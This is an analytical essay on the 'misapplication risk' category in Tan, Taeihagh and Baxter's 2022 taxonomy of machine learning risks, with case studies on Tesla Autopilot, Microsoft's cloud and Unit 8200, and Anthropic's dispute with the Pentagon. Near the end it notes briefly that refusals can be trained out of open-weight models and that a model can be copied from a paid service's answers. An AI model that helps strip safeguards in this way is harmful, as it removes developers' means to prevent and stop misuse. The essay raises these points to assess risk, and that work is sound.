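# Misapplication risk in Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter's taxonomy of machine learning risks

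## The taxonomy and the place of misapplication in it

Misapplication risk arises when someone uses a machine learning system for a purpose, or in a manner, that its creators did not intend. In machine learning (ML), software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The category comes from Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter's *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, a preprint of April 2022. Samson Tan was then at the National University of Singapore and the research arm of Salesforce, a business software company. Araz Taeihagh worked at the same university's school of public policy, and Kathy Baxter in Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use.

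Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter call their taxonomy the Machine Learning System Risk framework. It applies to ML systems, meaning the ML component or components of a piece of software. They chose this unit over whole technologies or industries because a system's design, implementation and use all contribute to its risk.

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter wrote the paper because two existing kinds of assessment each left something out. Practitioners of software risk assessment have mostly looked for threats to the organisation that builds the product. Tan and colleagues count only one risk, safety, that concerns users, society or the environment among the twelve in Susan Sherer's 1995 taxonomy, and only two, safety and human factors, that concern users among the sixty-four that Ronald Higuera and Yacov Haimes listed in 1996.

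Algorithmic impact assessment has the opposite weakness. Its practitioners start from the people a system affects and name harms such as discrimination, but Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter judge that they rarely trace a harm to a particular choice in the system's development. An engineer who learns that a product may discriminate still does not know what to change. One of the paper's examples is the Canadian government's questionnaire for automated decision systems, which the three consider comprehensive but lacking a well-defined taxonomy of impacts and a detailed look at the system. They also found little help in the legislation of the time, since the EU's draft AI Act and two American bills, one federal and one Californian, offered no guidance on systems of medium or lower risk.

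Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter define "risk" as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood of occurrence, and attribute this definition to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They cite ISO's Guide 73 of 2009, but the guide's main definition is "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as reproduced in *ISO 73, 2009*, an entry in InterPARES Trust's terminology database. Consequence and likelihood appear in the guide's fourth explanatory note, as a common way of expressing risk. ISO (2022) kept the main definition in its newer vocabulary, ISO 31073, and again left consequences and likelihood to a note. The authors do not explain their choice, but it suits their purpose. An effect on objectives may be good or bad, and the objectives are most naturally those of an organisation. Consequence and likelihood apply just as well to a pedestrian who has no stake in the product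 and can only be harmed by it. The authors describe what can go wrong but do not estimate consequence or likelihood for any system, leaving that to later work.

### Two orders of risk

The main division in the framework is between first-order and second-order risks. First-order risks arise directly from the choices people make when they conceive, design and implement an ML system, and they concern the ways it can fail. Second-order risks are the real-world harms that follow from those failures. For example, training a program to identify melanoma on images that are not diverse enough creates a first-order risk. A patient who undergoes unnecessary chemotherapy as a result has suffered a second-order harm. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter accept that further knock-on effects exist but do not cover them.

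They give nine first-order risks, in no particular order:

- Application risk comes from the use the creators intended. An autonomous weapon is inherently riskier than a customer service chatbot.
- Misapplication risk comes from uses they did not intend, such as treating a semi-autonomous car as a fully autonomous one.
- Algorithm risk is the risk that the learning algorithm, the model architecture or the training procedure does not suit the intended application.
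- Training and validation data risk comes from the data on which developers train and check the system. A self-driving car that learned from Swedish roads has never met a kangaroo.
- Robustness risk is the risk that the system fails, or cannot recover, when it encounters invalid, noisy or unfamiliar inputs.
- Design risk comes from the way developers turn a problem into an ML task, and from the components around the model. An automated essay grader for the GRE, an American admissions test, favoured longer words and longer essays over relevant content.
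- Implementation risk comes from the code, including bugs in open-source libraries that the developers did not write.
- Control risk is the difficulty of overriding or shutting down a running system. The property company Zillow had an automated system that went on to buy more than 6,000 houses after its price forecasts had gone wrong, and the company lost over $420 million.
- Emergent behavior risk comes from what systems learn to do after release, or begin to do when many of them interact. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racist remarks from Twitter users within a day.

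Each of the nine risks has its own risk factors, which are features of the system or its setting that raise or lower the risk. Application risk has ten, ranging from the domain of use to whether people can opt out. Misapplication risk has three: the ability to prevent misuse, to detect it and to stop it.

Misapplication does not fit neatly among the first-order risks. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter define these as risks that arise from choices in conception, design and implementation, but a misapplication is set off by the user's choice, possibly years after release. The three factors suggest a way to reconcile the two, though the authors do not spell it out. Whoever builds the system largely decides how hard it is to misuse, whether anyone would notice the misuse, and whether anyone could stop it. On this reading, the first-order risk lies in what the builder failed to do, and the user's act turns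 that risk into harm.

There are fewer second-order risks than first-order risks. Safety risk is the risk of physical or psychological injury from interaction with the system. Discrimination risk arises when a system encodes stereotypes about some social groups or performs disproportionately poorly for them. Security risk is the risk of loss or harm from deliberate subversion, as when an attacker adds carefully chosen noise to an image so that the system misreads it. Privacy risk is the risk of loss or harm from the leakage of personal information through the system. Environmental risk includes harm from the energy used in training and from the overfishing that could follow a wrong prediction about quotas. Organizational risk concerns the finances and reputation of whoever builds or uses the system. The last category, other ethical risks, includes psychological manipulation and the exploitation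 of people at scale.

### Where the list came from

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter started their list with safety, discrimination and environmental risk, which they drew from research on the impacts of algorithms. They took design, implementation, privacy, security and organizational risk from work on software risk. They then surveyed the ML literature for common themes and found training data, algorithms, robustness and emergent behavior, along with several risks already on the list. They added application, misapplication and control risk based on reporting on ML-related incidents and their own professional experience.

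Misapplication was not among the common themes that Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter drew from ML research. This is probably because a researcher who tests a model on a benchmark also decides what the model is for, so the question of misuse never comes up. As a result, the evidence for the category is thin. Where they introduce it, they cite only two works, both news articles about Teslas. They do not report how they searched for incidents or how many they examined. Their list is therefore good evidence that three people with relevant experience thought misapplication important, but it does not show how often misapplication happens.

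*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a later and more systematic review. Its 2026 version gathers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, including this one, and sorts them into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues found risks from Tan and colleagues in seven of the 24, close to the median of eight for all the frameworks. No subdomain is specifically for unintended use. Some cases would fall under malicious actors and others under overreliance and unsafe use. Slattery and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on the subject under lack of capability or robustness, where they describe the failure to include technical safeguards against unintended downstream uses as a common design oversight by developers. That fits the reading of misapplication as an omission by the developer. The subdomain is still an odd place for misapplication, because it is for systems that fail to fulfil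 their intended purpose, and a misapplied system may be very good at its intended purpose.

### Misapplication in the table of links

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues list the first-order risks that commonly lead to each second-order risk, with an example for nearly every link.

| Second-order risk | First-order risks that the authors link to it | Misapplication among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All nine | Yes |
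| Discrimination | Application, misapplication, algorithm, data, robustness, design, control | Yes |
| Security | Application, data, robustness, design, implementation | No |
| Privacy | Application, algorithm, data, design, control | No |
| Environmental | Application, algorithm, design, implementation | No |
| Organizational | All nine | Yes |

The table's safety example for misapplication is a driver who leaves the seat of a moving car, and its discrimination example is the use of celebrity photos to identify criminals by face recognition. Misapplication counts towards organizational risk only because every first-order risk does. The table has no row for other ethical risks.

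These links matter because practitioners can use them to rule out risks. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter concede that having two orders makes the framework more complicated, but they defend it because practitioners can "safely exclude a second-order risk from their list of concerns" if the system is not vulnerable to the associated first-order risk. If a harm can arise only through the five first-order risks in its row, then it cannot arise in a system free of all five, but this reasoning fails if the row omits even one risk that can lead to the harm.

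In a hypothetical case, a company sells face recognition software that wedding photographers use to sort their pictures, and an assessor works through the five entries in the taxonomy's privacy row. The intended use is harmless, and the guests have agreed to it. The developers trained the model on synthetic faces, so an attacker could not extract a real person's data from it, whatever the algorithm. By design, the software does not return the confidence scores that can help an attacker work out whose data went into training. The model runs on the company's own guarded servers, where nobody can steal it. The assessor finds no problem in any of the five entries and removes privacy from the list of risks. A police force then buys a licence and runs the software on street cameras to record who attends demonstrations. The software works correctly and the model leaks no data, but the people in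 the crowd have lost a good deal of privacy in the ordinary sense.

If the company had built the software for the police, the harm to the crowd would have been the same, but the assessor would have classed the problem as an application risk. Under that heading, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter say that increased surveillance should raise a system's risk because it adds to an organisation's power over the public.

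Tan and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, they headed the column "Common First-Order Risks", so they never offered complete lists. Second, they define privacy risk narrowly, as leakage, and under that name they mainly discuss the recovery of training data from a model, which is different from being watched in the street. Slattery and colleagues draw the same distinction. They cite Tan and colleagues' paper for privacy in the sense of a model leaking sensitive training data, and another work for privacy as freedom from government surveillance, and call the two "very different risks". Under the narrow definition, the police case belongs with the other ethical risks, where Tan and colleagues discuss surveillance capitalism, the business of mining people's data for insights into their future behaviour.

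Appealing to the word "common" defends the table but undermines the rule. A list of common causes is a useful prompt, but an assessor can't safely exclude a harm just because its common causes are absent. The narrow definition is the better reply, and it makes the privacy row consistent in the police case. But it does little to help the assessor, because it puts surveillance under a heading that has no row, so someone working down the table won't reach it. The discrimination row might remind them of police use, but only in connection with unequal error rates, and software that recognises everyone equally well would pass.

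The narrow definition also fails for leakage itself. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter illustrate how application risk leads to privacy risk with an authentication system that has to store biometric data. If a customer turns the photographers' software into a door lock, against the company's intentions, that customer also has to store biometric data, which can leak. Environmental risk works the same way. The application example there is a system that estimates seasonal fishing quotas poorly, and a fisheries agency could get equally bad quotas from a forecasting model built for another purpose. Application risk appears in all six rows of the table, and misapplication risk seems to belong in all six too, because the same use with the same effects counts as application or misapplication depending on what the creators intended.

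Tan and colleagues advise practitioners to map how a system's first-order risks lead to its second-order risks, and then to quantify them. They don't call their table a checklist, but people use taxonomies as checklists, and Slattery and colleagues recommend using their own subdomains that way in design reviews. Anyone using the 2022 table as a checklist should first add misapplication to the security, privacy and environmental rows, and give the other ethical risks a separate row.

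## What counts as misapplication

Whether a harmful use counts as misapplication affects what an assessor should do about it. A company can decline to build a product whose intended use is dangerous, but it has to guard against uses it did not intend. Tan and colleagues define misapplication risk as the risk an ideal system poses when people use it "for a purpose/in a manner unintended by its creators". They do not explain what makes a system ideal or how an assessor should find out what its creators intended, and most of the hard cases depend on one of these two points.

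### The ideal system

The natural reading of "ideal" is that the system does its intended task perfectly. It then has no defects that could cause harm, so any harm must come from the use. Tan and colleagues do not offer a test for misapplication, but this reading implies one: would the use still cause harm if the system did its intended task perfectly?

Tan and colleagues' main example of misapplication is a driver who leaves the seat of a semi-autonomous car while it is moving. The car's task is to steer and brake while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Even if it did this perfectly, it could still crash, because sooner or later it would hand over control with no one in the driver's seat. They also mention a car whose software misclassifies the moon as a traffic light on an expressway, which they list under robustness risk. A car that worked perfectly would not make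 this mistake, so the harm comes from a defect.

"Perfectly" has to mean perfectly at the intended task. A car that could handle every situation alone would not need a driver, so leaving the driver's seat empty would do no harm. "Perfectly" can't cover safeguards either, because nobody could misuse a system with perfect safeguards and the category would be empty. Tan and colleagues presumably had only the task in mind, since they treat the ability to prevent, detect and stop misuse as varying between systems.

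A system that performs its intended task perfectly can still make mistakes at another. Suppose a forager uses an app for identifying garden flowers on a wild mushroom. The app has never got a flower wrong, but it identifies the mushroom as a harmless species, and the forager eats it and falls ill. This is misapplication, even though a wrong answer caused the harm. The category therefore includes both software that fails at a task it wasn't built for and software that works as well as usual but is put to a harmful use, such as face recognition at a demonstration.

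Another of the paper's examples passes the test only if the system's task is to rank faces by similarity. In this example, police officers run a celebrity's photo, or a composite image, through a face recognition system in place of a real photo of the suspect. A perfect ranking system would return people who look like the celebrity, and the police might arrest one of them. If the task were instead to report only true matches, a perfect system would return the celebrity or nobody, and no innocent person would come under suspicion. Even with a ranking system, the harm that concerns Tan and colleagues is discrimination, which they say follows when the misuse is "coupled with performance disparities" between groups. Those disparities are a defect that a perfect system would not have.

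The ideal-system condition is more useful for separating the causes of a harm than for deciding which cases count as misapplication, because it would exclude too many. In the police search, the harm has two causes, which the force would have to fix separately. The officers' shortcut puts innocent people under suspicion, and the unequal accuracy makes minorities bear more of the errors.

### Purpose and manner

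Tan and colleagues put a slash between "purpose" and "manner", so a departure from either counts as misapplication. A new purpose is usually easy to recognise. One of their examples is a customer who uses computer vision software for physiognomy, which means judging a person's character from their face. But the driver who leaves the seat is still using the car to get somewhere, and the officer with the celebrity photo is still looking for a suspect. Only the manner is wrong in these two cases, so a licence that listed permitted purposes would allow them.

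The manner of use includes how closely a person supervises the system and what kind of input they give it. Creators therefore have to describe the intended use in some detail before anyone can say that a user has departed from it.

### Whose intention counts

Tan and colleagues discuss an automated essay scorer in three settings. If it only gives feedback on ungraded homework, a slight inaccuracy does little harm. Inaccuracy matters more in graded school assignments, and most in a national exam, where a small error can keep a student out of the university or course they wanted. They use the scorer to show how application risk rises with the stakes, and do not say who chose the setting. Under their definition, though, the category of risk depends on who chose it. The risk is an application risk if the vendor built the scorer for national exams. If the vendor built it for homework and an education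 ministry decided to use it for exams, the vendor faces a misapplication risk.

The ministry's exam would still cause harm even if the homework scorer it used were ideal. A scorer can work perfectly for homework while marking an essay a point too high or too low, because the student only needs to know what to improve. It also doesn't have to withstand cheating, because nobody gains much by fooling a tool that awards no grade. People do gain by fooling an exam scorer, and Tan and colleagues note that students have exploited other automated graders.

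For the ministry, the exam is the intended use. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the developer who builds a system from the deployer who puts it into service and the user who interacts with it. Tan and colleagues write only of "creators", and it is unclear whether that includes a ministry that sets up an exam around a vendor's model. If it does, the vendor and the ministry can both assess the exam correctly and put it under different headings. This is harmless as long as each assesses its own risks, because they have different ways of reducing them. The vendor can refuse a licence, and the ministry can have teachers mark the essays as well. But anyone who merges the two assessments, or counts incidents by category, has to say whose intentions they are using.

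A change of setting does not by itself make a use a misapplication. Tan and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learned from Swedish data and then meets kangaroos in Australia. They put this under training and validation data risk, even though the car may drive perfectly in Sweden. They explain that developers sometimes have no data from the place where they plan to deploy a system and have to use an approximation. Such a developer intends the car for Australia, and a car that cannot recognise a kangaroo is not ideal for that task. If the manufacturer had sold the car for Swedish roads only and an owner had shipped it to Australia, driving it there would be a misapplication under the definition.

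All this assumes that someone can establish what the creators intended. A vendor has a reason to state a narrow purpose, because any harm outside it then looks like the customer's fault. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes it harder to shift blame this way. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider specifies it in instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The vendor of the essay scorer therefore could not advertise it to exam boards and then call exams an unintended use.

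Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks of such misuse along with those of the intended use. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

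Tan and colleagues' category is wider than the Act's because it includes unforeseeable uses and systems at every level of risk. The Act's limit is sensible for someone carrying out an assessment. A manufacturer can foresee that drivers will stop paying attention, but no company can prepare for every use a customer might think of.

### Systems without a single purpose

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can serve so many purposes that it has no single intended one. IBM's *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI*, a 2025 entry in the company's atlas of AI risks, treats this as a risk in itself. If nobody has specified how, where and for what purpose people will use a model, it is hard to determine which risks are relevant. Existing taxonomies define risks but give little or no guidance on which ones apply to a particular use, according to *Developing a Risk Identification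 Framework* (2025).

The ideal-system test is hard to apply here because the model has no definite task to be perfect at. If the task is to do whatever the user asks, then a perfect model would write a phishing email on request, and the fraudster would be using it as intended. Developers avoid this conclusion by publishing usage policies that list forbidden uses. But these lists do not describe what the model is for, and they leave many uses that are neither intended nor forbidden. For example, a couple might ask a chatbot to decide who is right in their arguments, which the developer probably neither intended nor banned.

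The 2022 paper is ambiguous about whether a use must be prohibited, or merely unintended, to count as misapplication. Tan and colleagues define misapplication by what the creators did not intend, but when they explain how to detect and stop it, they also refer to "prohibited applications" and an "unacceptable application". The difference hardly matters for a narrow product, because the vendor can forbid everything outside the intended use, but for a general-purpose model it determines whether the couple's request counts as misapplication.

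Counting an unintended use that the developer doesn't mind as misapplication would follow the definition more closely, but the three risk factors would not help to assess it, since the developer has no reason to prevent, detect or stop it. A better rule, which Tan and colleagues do not propose, would be to treat a use as intended once the developer knows that it is common and lets it continue. The use would then fall under application risk, where an assessor considers how much is at stake and whether the people affected need special protection.

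### Two objections

Misapplication is an awkward fit among the first-order risks because the user chooses how to apply the system. The best reply is that all three risk factors are abilities of the developer. This holds even for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because it chose to publish the model and thereby gave up most of its ability to detect and stop misuse.

First-order risks are supposed to relate to the ways a system can fail. Misapplication can meet this criterion even when the system is ideal, because the ideal-system condition covers the task and not the safeguards. For example, a car that steers flawlessly can still fail to detect that the driver's seat is empty. Tan and colleagues are not quite consistent about their criteria, since they introduce the nine risks by saying that some arise from "intended and unintended use", which the criteria do not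 mention.

If misapplication risk depends only on the maker's capacities, the framework has no factor for how often users will attempt a misuse. A driver who believes that the car can drive itself is more likely to leave the seat than one who knows that it can't. Tan and colleagues count people's understanding of machine learning as a factor in application risk, and it seems to matter at least as much for misapplication risk.

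One could also object that the category groups careless users with malicious ones. A driver who trusts a car too much has little in common with the forum users Hoffmann describes, who in 2023 used a speech synthesis model to make hateful imitations of celebrities' voices. Hoffmann's own category of "AI misuse" covers only malicious use, though Hoffmann grants that people also misuse AI without malice, for example to do their homework. The reason for sorting harms by intent is that malicious users call for different interventions than developers do.

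Tan and colleagues do not discuss this, but they could answer that many defences work against both kinds of user. A sensor that stops the car when the driver's seat is empty works whatever the driver intended, and a company can close an account without knowing why the customer broke the rules. A single category also avoids awkward decisions about people in between, such as someone who climbs into the back seat as a stunt, who means no harm but is more than careless. Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle.

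Some defences work only against careless misuse. Clear instructions help a driver who has misunderstood the car, but they don't stop a fraudster. Careless misuse should also become rarer as people get to know a product, whereas malicious users will look for a way around each new safeguard. Tan and colleagues want practitioners to quantify the risks they identify, so it would be better to estimate careless and malicious misuse separately, even if both stay under one heading.

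### Related terms in other classifications

Harini Suresh and John Guttag of MIT use the term "deployment bias" for a mismatch between the problem a model is supposed to solve and the way people actually use it. One of their examples is a tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which courts use to help set sentence lengths. Tan and colleagues cite their framework, first posted in 2019. Deployment bias is close to misapplication, but it doesn't require the system to be ideal, so it can affect an inaccurate model as easily as an accurate one.

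IBM's *Improper usage risk for AI*, another entry in the company's atlas, concerns the use of a model for a purpose its designers did not intend. It would not cover the driver who leaves the seat, who uses the system for its intended purpose but in an unintended way. IBM worries that people who reuse a model without understanding its original data and design will get unexpected behaviour from it. This concern fits the forager's app well, but not the police force that watches a demonstration, because the software there behaves as the police expect.

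Hoffmann's classification splits misapplication across several categories. It puts malicious cases under AI misuse, which is intentional, and cases where drivers stop monitoring a partly automated car under failures of human oversight, which are unintentional. Hoffmann's "integration harm" comes closest to the ideal-system condition, because it arises when a working system does damage in an unsuitable context. One example is Amazon's search engine, which ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones while working normally. But Amazon was using the search engine for its intended purpose, so Tan and colleagues would class this as an application risk.

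Slattery and colleagues, whose AI Risk Repository includes the 2022 paper, code risks by subject and by cause. The causal codes cover whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Their published table gives these codes only for each framework as a whole, and Tan and colleagues' row has a mark in every column. Under the coding rules, misapplication should count as human-caused, because the examples of human causes include improper use, and as post-deployment, because the examples of post-deployment risks include misuse. Its intent should be coded "other", which includes risks that can occur both intentionally and unintentionally.

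Few risks in the repository have that combination of codes. Slattery and colleagues classify 18% of risks as human, intentional and post-deployment, the most common combination. Only 4% are human, unintentional and post-deployment, and 3% are human and post-deployment with "other" for intent. These groups include risks besides misuse, but people who write risk taxonomies still seem to have paid far more attention to malicious users than to careless ones.

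## Preventing, detecting and stopping unintended use

Tan and colleagues expect misapplication risk to fall as an organisation gets better at preventing, detecting or stopping misuse.

As an example of prevention, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter describe a semi-autonomous car that slows to a stop if the driver's hands leave the wheel or the weight on the driver's seat drops sharply while the car is moving. They concede that people can bypass such failsafes and cite a 2021 test in which Consumer Reports engineers got a Tesla to drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

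To detect misuse, a company could build in a component that alerts it when a customer's inputs resemble those of a prohibited application, such as physiognomy. Without one, the company has to rely on whistleblowers and journalists, and Tan and colleagues expect that most misuse would then go unnoticed. The company also needs a way to stop the misuse it finds, such as closing the account of a customer who uses its computer vision software for face recognition in predictive policing. An instant shutdown may save more people than a slow one.

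These abilities are harder to separate than the list suggests. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has already begun the misuse, so a car that then slows down has detected and stopped it, not strictly prevented it. The empty seat appears as an example under both prevention and detection, and an assessor who counts the same sensor under both will underestimate the risk.

Tan and colleagues also say that the ability to stop misuse is directly related to control risk. Control risk mostly concerns operators who want to stop a system that has gone wrong. In a misapplication, the operator is often happy with what the system is doing, so someone else needs to be able to stop it. For example, a police force can turn off its face recognition software at any time, which keeps control risk low, but misapplication risk stays high if the vendor can't turn it off.

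### How the factors combine

Tan and colleagues give no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate how the factors interact. Suppose that users try to misuse a system 10,000 times in a year. Prevention blocks 90% of the attempts and lets 1,000 through. The company detects 800 of these and stops half of those. The other 600 misuses continue, 200 because the company never noticed them and 400 because it could not stop them.

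If the company prevents a share p of A attempts, detects a share d of the rest, and stops a share s of those it detects, then A × (1 − p) × (1 − d × s) attempts continue. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Misuses that continue |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| Stopping always works | 200 |
| Detection finds nothing | 1,000 |
| Prevention blocks 95% of attempts | 300 |
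| Users make half as many attempts | 300 |

Prevention works on its own, but detection and stopping each have no effect without the other, because the formula multiplies them. For example, being able to close any account in a second doesn't help a company that never learns which account to close.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It applies the same detection rate to everyone, but people who get past a safeguard are probably more determined and better at hiding than average. It also counts a misuse the same whether the company stops it after a minute or after a year.

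### Prevention: Tesla's driver assistance

The driver in the 2022 paper was a man the California Highway Patrol investigated in 2021 for riding in the back seat of a moving Tesla. The car had Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that maintains a distance from the car in front. A driver had to supervise Autopilot at all times.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, found a more ordinary problem than back-seat stunts. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary with which it closed its investigation, the agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

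- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

Not all 467 crashes should be counted as misapplications. The frontal crashes fit the definition best, since Tesla intended the driver to watch the road. The crashes on slippery roads also fit where drivers used Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. The crashes that followed accidental switch-offs are more doubtful, because a driver who doesn't know which functions are on may have been misled by a confusing design. NHTSA attributed at least 13 fatal crashes in part to "foreseeable driver misuse", a phrase close to the one in the EU's AI Act.

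NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) contains the evidence on drivers' attention. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

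These drivers had complied with the car's safeguard by meeting Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, yet they were not watching the road properly. Tan and colleagues warn that people can bypass failsafes, but these drivers did not need to bypass this one. An assessor therefore has to ask whether a safeguard measures the right thing as well as whether someone can defeat it.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update with more prominent warnings. Its filing said that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, but Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla also made clear it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, which doesn't show that the update failed, because we can't tell from that number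 how many crashes it prevented. The document also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A safeguard that users can turn off will help least the people who most need it. In preliminary tests under one condition, NHTSA could find no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This measures only installation. The same month, Tesla discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) pointed out that this steered owners towards Tesla's paid Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD. FSD does more of the driving but still needs an attentive driver, so the problem of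 preventing unintended use has moved to a more capable product.

Not every FSD crash is a misapplication either. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine incidents, one of them fatal, in an investigation the agency escalated in March 2026. The investigation concerns software that may fail to detect when glare or dust has impaired its cameras, a defect that belongs under robustness risk. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported on filings that listed one of the two systems as engaged in three more fatal crashes. Engagement alone does not show what the driver was doing, and redactions in the public records make that harder to find out.

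### Detection: Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said a company review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

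Microsoft had already looked into the matter, and said in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It changed its position because of the work of journalists, whom Tan and colleagues say a company should not rely on to learn of misuse. The case fits their warning but can't confirm their estimate that most misuse would go unnoticed, because misuse that journalists miss leaves no public record to count.

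Microsoft also may not have been able to use the kind of detector they propose. Smith said that the company had not examined the customer's content, because of its privacy commitments, and had relied on its own business records. Tan and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing how to assess impacts after release, that platforms without access to customer data find it hard to tell whether customers are causing harm. They do not apply this point to the detection factor, where it matters at least as much. A component that checks inputs for signs of a prohibited use has to read those inputs, and many customers, such as hospitals and banks, have good reasons to refuse that access.

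A provider can still learn something from records that reveal no content, such as which services a customer buys and how much data it stores. These signals are weaker because a very large audio archive, for example, might belong to an intelligence agency or to a call centre.

Disabling the services may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Cutting off the customer counts as success for a vendor assessing its own product, even though the people whose calls the unit recorded may be no better off. Much of the case also concerned storage, which is not an ML system in the framework's sense.

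### Stopping: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should have the power to limit how Claude is used. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), following the court's account, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which Anthropic refused to accept in February. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

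Anthropic challenged the decision, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it two to one on September 25. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

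On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that the Secretary did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

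Whatever the full court decides, the government's argument shows a gap in the third factor. Tan and colleagues treat the ability to stop misuse as only lowering risk. For a customer, the same ability creates the risk that a vendor will change or withdraw a system during an operation. An army has reason to worry about this, and so does a hospital that depends on outside software. An assessment made from only one side will miss either the reduction in the vendor's misapplication risk or the increase in the customer's risk of losing the system.

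A contract could narrow the conflict by listing the uses that allow the vendor to intervene and by requiring the vendor to give notice first. However, notice would give a customer who really is misusing the system time to continue. Such a contract would also not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which uses to allow.

### Models that anyone can download

A customer who does not want to depend on the vendor can use a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer then cannot see the inputs or cut off a user by closing an account. It can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies that people already have.

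In the worked example, this puts detection at or near zero, so nearly all of the 1,000 misuses that get past prevention continue. Prevention is weaker as well. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. A licence that forbids some uses may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but will do little to stop an anonymous fraudster.

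A developer can also lose the ability to detect and stop misuse when attackers copy its model. Under security risk, Tan and colleagues describe attackers who reconstruct a model from the answers of a paid online service and then run the copy independently. The developer cannot monitor that copy, so detecting and stopping misuse requires good security. The paper does not make this connection.

### How many people will try

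None of the three factors covers how often users will attempt a misuse, so the 10,000 attempts in the worked example are an assumption. But halving the number of attempts would reduce misuse as much as raising prevention from 90% to 95%.

The maker has some influence over that number, and Tesla is again the best example. NHTSA noted that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas rival manufacturers tended to use words like "assist" or "team" in their names. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. If they tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the rival systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

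California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that Tesla had 60 days to address its use of the term "autopilot" in marketing. Tesla then stopped using the term in its marketing in California, as the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). A letter in NHTSA's file on FSD objects to a Tesla function that could promote the system to drowsy drivers, contrary to the company's manuals.

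None of this shows how many crashes the name caused. NHTSA wrote only that the name "may" lead drivers to trust the automation too much. Comparing crash figures from before and after the name change will not show this either, because Tesla dropped the product at about the same time as the name.

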